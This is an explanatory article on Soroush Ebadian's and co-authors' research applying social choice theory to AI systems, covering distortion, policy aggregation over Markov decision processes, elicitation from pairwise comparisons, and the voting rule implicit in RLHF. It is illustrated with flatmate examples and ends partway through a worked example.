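# Soroush Ebadian's work on social choice and AI systems that serve many people

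## Who Soroush Ebadian is, and the ideas the work uses

Soroush Ebadian is a computer scientist who works on social choice, the study of rules, such as voting rules, that turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Ebadian and co-authors have applied the same mathematics to AI systems that serve many people, to decisions made with little information about what people want, and to sortition, the choice of a decision-making panel by lottery.

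Ebadian has a doctorate from the University of Toronto. The university's undated *Student Alumni* list gives Ebadian's current job as researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026), by Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, still lists Ebadian's affiliation as Toronto, but the paper first appeared at a conference in 2024 and the affiliation probably dates from then, so Anthropic is the better guess.

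Ebadian's most frequent co-author is Nisarg Shah, a professor at Toronto, whose curriculum vitae lists twelve joint conference papers between 2022 and 2025. Ebadian wrote "Policy Aggregation" (2024), on voting over what an AI system does, with Parand Alamdari and Harvard's Ariel Procaccia. Ebadian also worked with Daniel Halpern and Evi Micha on how much worse decisions become when voters answer only a few questions, and with Micha, Procaccia and Shah on sortition. Procaccia supervised Shah's doctorate, and Shah supervised Micha's.

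"Every Bit Helps", by Ebadian and Shah, won one of the three Outstanding Paper Awards given in 2025 by the AAAI, the main American association for AI research. Ebadian also works on fair division, the problem of splitting goods or chores among people with different tastes. Spliddit, a free website that does this for things such as rent and chores, stopped working in 2022. Procaccia credits Shah and Ebadian with restoring it and giving it a much better algorithm for chores.

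Ebadian does not seem to have given interviews or published a thesis that sets out a personal position. Every publication listed in ML Anthology's *Ebadian, Soroush* has co-authors, so the views described here come from joint papers and belong to all the co-authors.

### Three voters and three meals

Suppose three flatmates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, must agree on pizza, curry or soup for dinner. Each divides 100 points among the meals according to how much they would enjoy them.

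| | Pizza | Curry | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Ben | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Chloe | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The points are cardinal preferences because they show which meal a person likes better and by how much. Without the points, we would know only that Ana and Ben rank pizza over curry over soup, and that Chloe ranks curry over soup over pizza. These rankings are ordinal preferences. Most voting rules use ordinal preferences or even less information, because people find it easier to rank a few options than to score them accurately.

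Plurality counts first choices only, and the option with the most of them wins. Pizza gets two votes and curry one, so pizza wins.

Approval voting lets each voter tick as many options as they find acceptable. If each flatmate ticks every meal worth at least a third of their points, Ana and Ben tick pizza and curry, while Chloe ticks only curry. Curry wins with three ticks to pizza's two. The result depends on how good an option must be for each voter to tick it, which can't be worked out from a ranking. If Ana and Ben had ticked only their favourite, pizza would have won.

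The Borda count gives an option points for its place in each ranking. Here, first place earns two points, second earns one and third earns none. Pizza gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, curry gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and soup gets 1, so the flatmates need a tie-break. In a group this small, another option can at most tie with the plurality winner under Borda. With three voters who rank the options as Ana does and two who rank them as Chloe does, curry would win by seven points to six, although a majority puts pizza first.

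So the same three people get pizza, curry or a tie, depending on the rule. Under Borda, if Chloe moved soup from second place to last, pizza would rise to five points and win outright, even though nobody had changed their mind about pizza against curry. Borda thus lets the order of two options depend on how voters rank a third. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for three or more options either does the same or lets a single voter decide, provided it turns every possible set of rankings into a collective ranking and respects unanimous preferences.

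### Why the points do not settle it

Adding up the points instead of using a voting rule would make pizza the winner, with 140 points to 130 for curry and 30 for soup. The sum makes sense only if a point means the same for Ana as for Chloe, and nothing in their behaviour can confirm that. If all of Ana's numbers were multiplied by ten, or raised by fifty, Ana would still rank the meals in the same order and accept the same gambles, such as a sure curry over a coin-flip between pizza and soup. Ana's choices therefore can't show which numbers are the true ones, or how they compare with Chloe's.

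Anyone who wants a total therefore has to impose a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine which dinner wins. One such scale is the 100-point budget, which researchers call unit-sum. Another, unit-range, sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. With the flatmates' tastes unchanged, Ana and Ben each value curry at two thirds on the unit-range scale, Chloe values it at 1, and curry beats pizza by 2.33 to 2.

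Ebadian and colleagues adopt unit-sum, which they describe as the most common choice in their field. This convention is defensible and close in spirit to one person, one vote, but it gives a flatmate who hardly cares about dinner the same 100 points as one who would be miserable with the wrong dinner.

### Distortion

Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the total utility of the best option and that of the option a rule picks using limited information. If the distortion is 1, the rule always picks an option with the highest total utility, despite the missing information. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, the best option has three times the total utility of the chosen one.

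Suppose the flatmates' cook sees only their rankings and makes pizza. To find how bad that choice could be, we give each person one unit of utility in total and look for utilities that fit the rankings (ties allowed) and make pizza as poor as possible compared with another meal. In the worst case, Ana and Ben are indifferent, with a third of a unit on each meal, while Chloe puts everything on curry. Pizza is then worth 2/3 and curry 5/3, a ratio of 2.5. If the cook makes curry instead, the worst case is that Ana and Ben put everything on pizza while Chloe is indifferent. Pizza would then have been worth 7/3 and curry only 1/3, a ratio of 7. Pizza is therefore much the safer choice when the cook knows only the rankings.

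A lottery does better than either. If the cook makes pizza with probability 10/17 and curry with probability 7/17, the ratio is about 1.55 in both bad cases, and no other utilities that fit the rankings make it worse. The cook can't tell from the rankings which case is true, but the lottery limits the loss in both. This is why so much of the work on distortion concerns randomised rules, even though few real electorates would accept a lottery.

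In both bad cases, each person spreads their utility evenly over their top one, two or three meals and gives the rest nothing. Ebadian and colleagues proved that for any set of rankings and any lottery over the options, some profile of this kind attains the worst distortion. This is because the utilities that fit one person's ranking form a many-sided solid with these patterns as its corners, and a linear quantity reaches its maximum over such a solid at a corner. With *m* options, a computer therefore needs to consider only *m* patterns per voter instead of infinitely many utilities. The researchers used this to find the best lottery for *n* voters with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, whose size grows as *n* times *m*. The size of the earlier program by Boutilier and colleagues grew as *n* times *m* squared.

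Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006. Under unit-sum utilities, no rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a distortion below the order of √*m*, where *m* is the number of options, even if it uses a lottery. A rule that Ebadian designed with other co-authors reaches that order.

Such a bound describes growth but omits the constant factor, which matters when there are few options, as with a shortlist of four job candidates. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also computed the exact worst-case distortion, for up to five options, of rules that pick each option with a probability proportional to its score. One such rule, a Borda lottery, would give the flatmates pizza or curry with probability 4/9 each and soup with probability 1/9, for a distortion of about 1.91 on their rankings. The exact worst cases were significantly better than the growth bounds had suggested,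 and they changed the advice on which rule to use.

All these numbers depend on the unit-sum convention. Distortion measures the loss from not knowing people's utilities once someone has fixed a common scale, but it doesn't help choose that scale.

### Choosing how to act over time

An AI system usually makes a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. The standard model of such a series is the Markov decision process (MDP).

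Suppose the flatmates own a thermostat that chooses between two actions every hour, heat or rest. The flat is in one of two states, cold or warm. Heating a cold flat makes it warm by the next hour with probability 0.8, and heating a warm flat keeps it warm. Without heating, a warm flat turns cold with probability 0.4, and a cold flat stays cold. The states, the actions and these probabilities make up the MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

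A reward function gives each pair of state and action a number for how good that hour is for one person. Ana likes warmth and gets 1 for every warm hour. Ben pays the bill and gets −1 for every hour of heating. Chloe likes a cool flat and gets 1 for every cold hour. All other hours count as 0. The flatmates are the thermostat's principals, the people whose interests it should serve, and each has their own reward function.

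A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Heat when cold, rest when warm" is a policy, and so is "heat when cold, and toss a coin when warm".

The return is the reward a policy gives one person over the long run. It can be the average reward per step, or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. Under "heat when cold, rest when warm", the flat goes from cold to warm as often as from warm to cold, so the share of cold hours times 0.8 equals the share of warm hours times 0.4. This means the flat is warm two thirds of the time. Ana's average return is 0.67, Ben's is −0.33 because the heater runs in the cold third of the hours, and Chloe's is 0.33.

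| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never heat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heat when cold, rest when warm | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always heat | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the returns favours never heating. But if Ana had written 4 for each warm hour instead of 1, the sums would be 1, 2.67 and 3, and the thermostat would heat all the time, even though Ana ranks the policies the same way in both cases. This is the same problem as with the dinner points, but a designer is much more tempted to overlook it here, because reward functions look like engineering quantities that one can simply add.

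Voting on the policies would avoid the sum, but the table shows only three of them. Each probability in a policy can take any value from 0 to 1, so even this thermostat has infinitely many policies. No ballot can list them all, and first choices and places in a ranking lose their ordinary meaning.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers learn a reward function from people's preferences instead of writing one down. They show people pairs of a language model's outputs and record which one each person prefers. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that assigns a number to any output and tends to give higher numbers to the outputs people preferred. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. The reward model serves as the reward function, and the language model is the policy.

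The people who make the comparisons disagree with one another, as Ana, Ben and Chloe do, but the usual method still fits one reward model to all their comparisons. This aggregates their preferences, whether or not the developers think of it that way. Halpern (2025), in *New Paradigms in Social Choice*, counts the alignment of language models among the problems that closely resemble classical social choice but often fall outside its usual frameworks. One reason is that each person may have judged only a tiny fraction of the options.

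## Policy Aggregation: voting over what an AI system does

A thermostat in a shared flat might serve three people who want different things. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies the general version of this problem, in which everyone shares one Markov decision process (MDP) but has their own reward function, and the system must follow a single policy.

"Policy Aggregation" argues against the obvious solution of adding up the reward functions and choosing the policy with the highest total return. As with the thermostat, doubling one person's rewards can change the result, but behaviour can't reveal the scale of a person's rewards. The paper therefore seeks a method where multiplying a person's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the result.

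Voting rules that use only rankings qualify, but there are too many policies to list. The small test environment in the paper has 6^243 deterministic policies alone, a number with 190 digits.

### Policies as points, ranks as volumes

"Policy Aggregation" avoids this problem by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are the long-run frequencies of every pair of state and action. For the thermostat, the four coordinates are the shares of hours spent heating a cold flat, resting in a cold flat, heating a warm flat and resting in a warm flat. They add up to 1. The flat must also go from cold to warm as often as from warm to cold, so the share for resting in a warm flat is always twice the share for heating a cold one. Two conditions on four numbers leave a two-dimensional shape, which here is a triangle. Its corners are the three policies from the earlier table: never heating, heating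 only when cold, and always heating. Every other policy is a point in the triangle.

For larger problems, the shape is a many-sided solid in many dimensions, called the occupancy polytope. Division turns each point back into a policy. If the thermostat heats a cold flat in 20% of all hours and leaves it unheated in another 20%, the flat is cold in 40% of hours, and the policy is to heat it in half of those.

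A person's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by that person's reward. The policies Ana finds equally good therefore lie on a straight line across the triangle, with those Ana likes less on one side and those Ana likes more on the other. Ana's rank for a policy is the share of the triangle's area made up of policies Ana finds no better, which is also the probability that Ana likes the policy at least as much as one drawn at random from the triangle. In more dimensions, volume replaces area. Multiplying all of Ana's rewards by four changes neither the lines nor the ranks.

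| Policy | Ana's rank | Ben's rank | Chloe's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never heat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heat when cold, rest when warm | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Always heat | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### From ranks to a decision

Borda count now adds up the ranks, and never heating wins with a total of 2. Ana and Chloe want exact opposites, so their ranks always add up to 1 and the winner depends only on Ben's heating bill.

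Under α-approval, a person approves a policy if its rank for them is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. With α = 0.9, a person approves the policies that are at least as good for them as 90% of all policies. The paper loosely calls these the person's "top α fraction", though here they are the top 10%. Plurality is the case α = 1, where people approve only their optimal policies. Never heating wins with both α = 0.9 and α = 1, with approvals from Ben and Chloe.

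Quantile fairness protects Ana. A policy is *q*-quantile fair if its rank is at least *q* for everyone, and the max-quantile rule picks a policy with the highest achievable *q*. For the flatmates this is 0.5, because Ana and Chloe can't both have a higher rank. The thermostat then never heats a warm flat and heats a cold one with probability 0.68, which keeps the flat warm 58% of the time and gives Ben a rank of 0.75. A computer can find the highest *q* by binary search. For each guess, it works out the return each person needs to reach that rank, then solves a linear program to check whether any policy gives everyone the return they need. If several policies tie at the highest *q*, *Policy Aggregation* suggests choosing the one with the largest total return, so that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

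The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, gives any group a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share *s* of the people can block a policy if all its members prefer the same set of policies to it, and that set fills more than 1 − *s* of the total volume. Ana is a third of the household and prefers almost the whole triangle to never heating, so Ana alone can block the policy of never heating. To find a policy that no group can block, each person in turn cuts away the part of the polytope they like least, up to slightly less than 1/*n* of the total volume for *n* people. Some policies always remain, but which ones can depend on the order of the cuts. The flat ends up warm about 47% of the time if Ana cuts first, Ben second and Chloe last, and 67% of the time if the order is reversed.

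### Why everyone can have at least 37%

The best *q* depends on how much people disagree, but Alamdari and colleagues prove that it never falls below 1/e, about 36.8%, however many people there are. The proof uses the centroid of the polytope, its centre of mass. An inequality that Branko Grünbaum published in 1960 shows that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policies that a person considers exactly as good as the centroid form such a cut, so at least 1/e of all policies are no better than the centroid for that person. With *k* pairs of state and action, the guarantee is (1 − 1/*k*) to the power *k* − 1, which falls towards 1/e as *k* grows.

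Suppose there is one state, with three actions and three people, each of whom dislikes a different action and is indifferent between the other two. The polytope is again a triangle, and its centroid plays each action a third of the time. A person finds a policy no better than the centroid if it plays their disliked action at least a third of the time. These policies form a smaller triangle with sides two thirds as long and 4/9 of the area. No policy can do better for all three people, because every policy plays some action at least a third of the time. The guarantee for *k* = 3 is also 4/9, so it can't be improved.

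The paper's example of this has an error. In it, each person likes one action and is indifferent between the rest. With three actions, the centroid then gives everyone a rank of 5/9, which is above the bound. The proof mistakenly measures the policies a person finds better than the centroid instead of those they find no better. Reversing the rewards fixes the example, and the theorem still holds.

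The bound is twice as good as the one Yakov Babichenko and co-authors found when they introduced quantile fairness for dividing indivisible goods, and theirs also relied on an unproven conjecture. The new bound is only a minimum, though. The centroid is the same policy whatever people want, and it can be wasteful. In the flat, it runs the heater 44% of the time to keep the flat warm for 56% of the hours, when running it 28% of the time would be enough. "Policy Aggregation" therefore looks for the best *q* instead of stopping at the centroid.

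### What a computer can find

Plurality is the easiest rule to compute in an ordinary election, but one of the hardest when people vote over policies. Any network of people can be turned into a policy vote by creating one state for each link, where the system must side with one of the two linked people. Linked people can't both get their ideal policy, so finding the policy that is ideal for the most people means finding the largest group with no links inside it. This is the maximum independent set problem, and no fast algorithm can come close to the best answer in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

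The authors also prove that α-approval is NP-hard for any α above 7/8. It is easy for α at or below 1/e, since everyone can approve the same policy. Their results leave the range in between open. They suspect that Borda is hard too.

In practice, "Policy Aggregation" uses integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For α-approval, the program needs one yes-or-no variable per person, which may be "yes" only if the policy gives that person the return they require. Modern solvers often handle such programs well, even though performance is poor in the worst case. A similar program approximates Borda, but it rounds returns down to a grid and doesn't guarantee a score within a fixed percentage of the best. A max-quantile policy does have such a guarantee. If everyone's rank is at least *q*, the policy's Borda score is at least *q* times the highest possible score.

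### The warehouse experiment

The test environment has five warehouses, each of which can be normal, risky or having an incident, which gives 243 states. At each step the system monitors one warehouse or none, so it has six actions. Monitoring carries a penalty of 1 and returns a warehouse to normal. An unmonitored warehouse moves one stage closer to an incident with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Each person cares about certain warehouses and loses 100 to 250 points for an incident there, multiplied by a personal scale factor between 0.25 and the number of people. With ten people, one person's factor can be 40 times another's.

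"Policy Aggregation" tests six rules on ten random instances of two scenarios. In one, five people each care about a different warehouse; in the other, ten people each care about a random set of warehouses. The paper rescales each person's returns to the unit-range scale of 0 to 1, then compares the rules by Gini index and Nash welfare. The Gini index is 0 when everyone does equally well and rises with inequality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the rescaled returns, so it is high only if nobody does very badly.

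| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| 0.9-approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| 0.8-approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Egalitarian (raise the lowest return) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian (maximise the sum) | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |

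With five people, max-quantile and Borda treat everyone almost equally, while the utilitarian rule nearly ignores one person. The egalitarian rule also does badly, probably because whoever has the largest penalties always looks worst off. With ten people, max-quantile is still the most equal, but Borda and both approval rules have higher Nash welfare. Borda's lead over max-quantile is about as large as the standard errors, so ten instances are too few to tell which is better on that measure.

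"Policy Aggregation" estimates the ranks in its experiment by drawing 500,000 random policies and fitting a smooth curve to each person's returns. It doesn't specify how the policies were drawn, which matters because picking random action probabilities in each state doesn't spread the policies evenly over the polytope.

### Would simple rescaling do as well?

The experiment shows that raw sums give very poor results when people's scales differ by a factor of up to 40, but not that volume is the best remedy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes a much older one, which is to add up people's returns on the unit-range scale, and compares it to "one person, one vote". The result doesn't depend on the original scales either, and finding it takes only a few linear programs, with no volumes to estimate. Alamdari and colleagues use the same rescaling to measure their results, but they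 don't include the rescaled sum among the rules they compare.

Volume ranks use the same information about people as rescaled returns, because a person's order of all policies, including those that randomise, already determines their reward function except for its scale and starting point. Both methods put that information on a common scale, but someone must still decide whether to add up the results or protect the worst-off person. In the flat, with either scale, adding up the results favours never heating, and Ana gets nothing. Raising the lowest value keeps the flat warm 50% of the time with rescaled returns and 58% with volume ranks. The experiment changed the scale but didn't try the most obvious alternative to volume, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from volume itself.

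Volume ranks have an advantage over rescaled returns when someone dreads an option that nobody would choose. Suppose one person scores actions A and B at 1 and 0, and another wants only B. A rule that makes the lowest value as high as possible plays A half the time on either scale. Now add an action C that the first person scores at −99 and the second doesn't want. C is so much worse that, after rescaling, the first person seems almost as happy with B as with A, and the share of A drops to 1%. With volume ranks, it drops only to 9%.

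Much of the research on fairness in reinforcement learning maximises a welfare function of people's returns instead of using either method in this form. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is one example. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of such functions that includes the average, Nash welfare and the return of the worst-off person, and *FairDICE* (2025) uses a similar family. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalised Gini function, which gives more weight to people who are worse off.

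Alamdari and colleagues reject this approach because the results change with the scale or starting point of the rewards. This objection is weaker against Nash welfare than against the others. Doubling Ana's returns doubles the product of everyone's returns for every policy, so the winner stays the same. Adding a constant to her returns can change the winner, unless one first subtracts what each person would get without an agreement, which *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) calls the disagreement value. Another argument for Nash welfare is a result by Mandal and Gan, cited in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), that it is the only common fairness objective that satisfies all the natural axioms they consider.

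Most newer applications still use cardinal methods. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, treat writing a text as an MDP in which each action adds a word or part of a word. Each person's utility for a finished statement is the probability that a language model representing that person would write it. They maximise Nash welfare to get a lottery over statements that no group could improve on with its proportional share of the probability. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' normalised preferences and acknowledges that someone must first choose a common normalisation.

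### Copies of an action

Volume ranks depend on how the designer lists the actions, a problem that rescaling avoids. Suppose again that there are two people and one state, and that one person wants A and the other wants B. The polytope is a line from "always A" to "always B", and max-quantile plays A half the time. Adding a second action identical to B changes nothing for either person, but it turns the line into a triangle with more of its area near the two copies of B. If the system plays A with probability *a*, a share (1 − *a*)² of all policies is no better for the person who wants B, and the remaining share is no better for the person who wants A. These shares are equal at *a* = 0.29, so max-quantile now plays A 29% of the time instead of 50%. With ten copies of B, it plays A 7% of the time.

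The calculation follows directly from the definitions, but the paper doesn't discuss the problem. Whoever writes the list of actions can therefore influence the outcome, even by accident. Maximizing the lowest rescaled return would keep A at 50% with any number of copies, because copies don't change which returns are possible.

Procaccia has since worked on the same weakness in RLHF. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding near-duplicate answers can substantially change the reward function that standard RLHF learns. Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other, so near-copies split their weight. This also relies on volume, but in a space where similar answers lie close together, whereas a copied action adds a new dimension to the occupancy polytope. Merging identical actions,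 or measuring volume over outcomes instead of actions, could repair the policy aggregation method, but someone would have to decide which outcomes count as different. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, similarly note that the weighted method is robust only relative to a chosen measure of distance.

Nobody seems to have extended or criticised the volume method in print since 2024. Even the survey by Halpern and colleagues, which Procaccia co-wrote, only cites the paper in a list.

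### Manipulation and other limits

Alamdari and colleagues expect that people could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as they can under any reasonable voting rule. They argue that this would be difficult if the system infers rewards from behaviour, because a person would have to act in a way that shifts the inferred ranks, and so the final policy, in their favour.

Earlier work makes this less reassuring. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) had a robot infer one reward function from the behaviour of two simulated people on a small grid. When the two had conflicting goals, a solver found misleading behaviour that served one of them better than honesty. When their goals were similar, honesty was best. This isn't a direct test, because the solver knew what the other person had done and the robot didn't use volume ranks, but it shows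 that learning from behaviour doesn't by itself prevent manipulation. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found that people reveal their true preferences if they earn enough of their reward through their own actions. A thermostat that watches the flatmates for a week and then runs for years would hardly meet that condition.

The method also needs each person's full ranking of the policies, which their behaviour may not reveal. Ben and Chloe would both leave the heater off, so an observer could not tell them apart, but they rank the other policies differently. If the system assumed Chloe had Ben's ranking, max-quantile would keep the flat warm 67% of the time instead of 58%. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well,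 even with unlimited data. Alamdari and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the system has learned the rewards accurately.

They also assume a known environment with a finite number of states and actions, and they say that going beyond thousands of people, states or actions will require better algorithms. The shared model also leaves out some disagreements. For example, it gives everyone the same discount factor, whereas *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies principals who differ in how much they care about the future. The method is still far from able to handle language models, because every partial text is a separate state and paraphrases would bring back the problem of copies on a huge scale.

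## The cost of asking few questions, and the debate on learning from human feedback

Policy aggregation requires each person's ranking of every policy. Chatbot developers know much less, because each person who rates a model's outputs sees only a tiny fraction of what the model could write. In *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, Ebadian, Halpern and Micha (2024) study how good a collective decision can be when each person answers only a few questions of the form "do you prefer A or B?". Their first example is RLHF, and their second is Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's comments about a public issue.

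Metric distortion measures the loss. People and options are points in a space, and the closer an option is to a person, the better it suits them. The best option has the smallest total distance to everyone, and the distortion is how many times larger the chosen option's total distance can be. If the designer knows everyone's full ranking, the best possible guarantee without a lottery is 3. Halpern and Shah helped find a rule that achieves it.

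### Why some loss is unavoidable

Suppose *n* people each answer *t* comparisons between two of *m* options. The options then appear 2*tn* times in total, so some option appears at most 2*tn*/*m* times. With 100 options and five comparisons per person, at most a tenth of the people compare that option with anything.

The other nine tenths would give the same answers whether they loved or hated the neglected option. Suppose they all stand at one spot. If the designer chooses the neglected option, it may lie at distance 2 from that spot, with every other option at the spot. If the designer chooses any other option, the neglected one may be at the spot, with all the others at distance 2. In both cases, the people who did compare the neglected option can stand halfway, at distance 1 from every option, which is consistent with any answers they gave. For every 100 people, the total distance to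 the chosen option is 90 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 190, while the total distance to a better one is 10, a ratio of 19. The same calculation with *m* and *t* gives a distortion of at least *m*/*t* − 1, however the designer picks the questions or combines the answers.

### A tournament that comes close

The algorithm in the paper asks each person all their questions in one sitting. With 100 options and five questions per person, it runs a tournament of 20 rounds, each with a different twentieth of the people. The first round has six options. Just over half of the group give one point each to their favourite, which takes five comparisons to find. The others then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points. There is one more giver than remover, so one point is left, and the option that holds it goes into the next round with five new options.

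The proof uses the fact that if someone prefers A to B, then A and B are at most twice as far apart as that person is from B. So if A is far from B, that person is also far from B. When many people prefer A to B, or prefer A to a third option that others prefer to B, people's total distance from B can't be much smaller than their total distance from A. Each round supplies this evidence from only a twentieth of the people, so the guarantee weakens as the number of rounds grows. The guarantee is 6⌈(*m* − 1)/*t*⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up, or 121 in this example. The factor of 6 allows for rounding in small groups. If the people divide evenly into 20 groups, the same proof gives 81.

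The tournament uses earlier people's answers to choose later people's questions, which is impossible if everyone answers at once and which a designer may consider unfair. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha therefore work out what happens under each restriction. The last two columns apply their formulas to 100 options and five questions.

| Questions may depend on other people's answers | Questions may depend on the person's own earlier answers | Growth of the distortion | No method can guarantee less than | Proven guarantee |
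|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | *m*/*t* | 19 | 121 |
| Yes | No | *m*/*t*, plus at most log *m* | 19 | 139 |
| No | Yes | *m*²/*t*², up to logarithms | 100 | 6,001 |
| No | No | *m*²/*t* | about 2,000 | 6,001 |

The guarantee in the third row comes from the method for the fourth, which is better when there are so few questions.

Other people's answers matter much more than a person's own. A designer who fixes all questions in advance must spread them over 4,950 pairs, so only one person in 990 is asked about any given pair. If everyone has the same two favourites, only the people asked about that pair can show which is better. The tournament drops most options early and uses later answers to compare those that remain.

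### What carries over to RLHF

The counting argument also applies to chatbots. If hardly anyone rates a certain kind of output, we can't tell from the ratings whether people would like it. But the numbers don't apply, because they are for the worst case, which real preferences may never come close to, and for choosing a single winner, whereas a language model has to give a good answer to every prompt.

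The assumption about distances is also strong. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha defend it by arguing that a person who judges outputs by their features may have an ideal point and prefer outputs close to it. But if Ana loves both pizza and curry, and Ben loves pizza, the triangle inequality puts curry near Ben as well, even though he may hate it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang make the same criticism in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) and drop the assumption.

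The biggest difference is generalisation. A reward model gives similar outputs similar scores, so one comparison provides information about thousands of outputs that nobody has rated. The theorem does not account for this. Without generalisation, the distortion would have no upper limit, because a language model can write far more texts than people could ever compare, and some would get no comparisons. Ebadian and co-authors acknowledge this problem and suggest assuming that the options come from a space with few features. RLHF already relies on something similar, so its results depend on how well the reward model generalises.

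### Asking how much

A comparison doesn't show how strongly a person feels. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) assumes that the designer already has everyone's full ranking and can also ask each person λ questions of the form "how much is this option worth to you?". It returns to utilities instead of distances and doesn't assume that each person's utilities add up to the same total. Without these questions, the distortion would be unlimited. With λ questions, it is of order min(*n*, *m*)^(1/λ), and no method can do better than order *m*^(1/λ) when there are at least as many people as options. For 1,000 people and 1,000 options, the formula gives 1,000 for one question, about 32 for two and 10 for three, before constant factors.

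With one question per person, the method is to ask how much each person values their favourite option. No option can be worth more in total than the sum of these answers. The answers are divided among at most 1,000 favourites, so the favourite with the highest total is worth at least a thousandth of the sum.

When each person answers three questions, their first answer becomes their weight in the second round. The method then looks for a committee of 100 options that represents people in proportion to their weights, so that people with a large share of the weight never all prefer the same outside option to every option on the committee. Each person says how much their favourite option on the committee is worth to them. Those answers become the weights for choosing a committee of 10, which is the basis for the third question. The rankings then give minimum values for some of the other options.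 For example, if Ana values curry at 5 and ranks pizza higher, pizza must be worth at least 5 to her. The option with the highest total of these minimum values wins.

Perfectly representative committees don't always exist, so the proof uses approximate ones, which add a factor of just over 32. The bound also grows with the number of questions, so the guarantee for three questions is about 32 × 3 × 10 = 960, hardly better than the 1,000 for one. The theorem establishes how the distortion grows as *n* and *m* increase, but it doesn't show that the extra questions are worth asking in a group of this size. The result is stronger for assigning people to things, such as doctors to offices, where exactly representative committees exist and the guarantees are about 63 for two questions and 30 for three.

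The method also uses the numbers as people report them, so someone who multiplies all their answers by ten gets ten times the weight. The same problem led Alamdari and colleagues to reject sums of reward functions. Value questions therefore make most sense when people share a unit, such as money or hours saved. Ebadian and Shah also warn that the answers may be noisy.

### Which voting rule RLHF applies

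Both papers let the designer choose the questions, while other researchers have concentrated on how developers combine the answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use methods from social choice to help decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to aggregate it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, list nine papers linking social choice to RLHF that came out during the eight months they spent on theirs.

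RLHF contains a voting rule. The usual reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion. It assumes that people prefer output *x* to output *y* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the reward of *x* minus the reward of *y*. If the model can give every output its own score, the best fit makes each output's predicted share of wins equal to its actual share. An output with a higher reward has a higher predicted share against the same opponents, so the rewards rank the outputs by how often they win, which is a form of the Borda count.

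Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours outputs that most people find acceptable, which risks making them bland. They add that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the model. This changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win, though the step looks like data cleaning.

### When everyone agrees and the model does not

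A real reward model can't score each output separately, so it computes the reward from features of the text. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, a weighted sum of fixed features. They test learning methods against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one output to another, the model ranks the preferred output higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of outputs, it does so. They prove that the standard method fails both axioms, as does any other method that minimises a loss function of the usual convex kind.

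In a small example adapted from the start of their proof, three answers differ in detail and politeness. Of the people who compare them, 60% like both features equally, while 40% like politeness and dislike detail twice as much.

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

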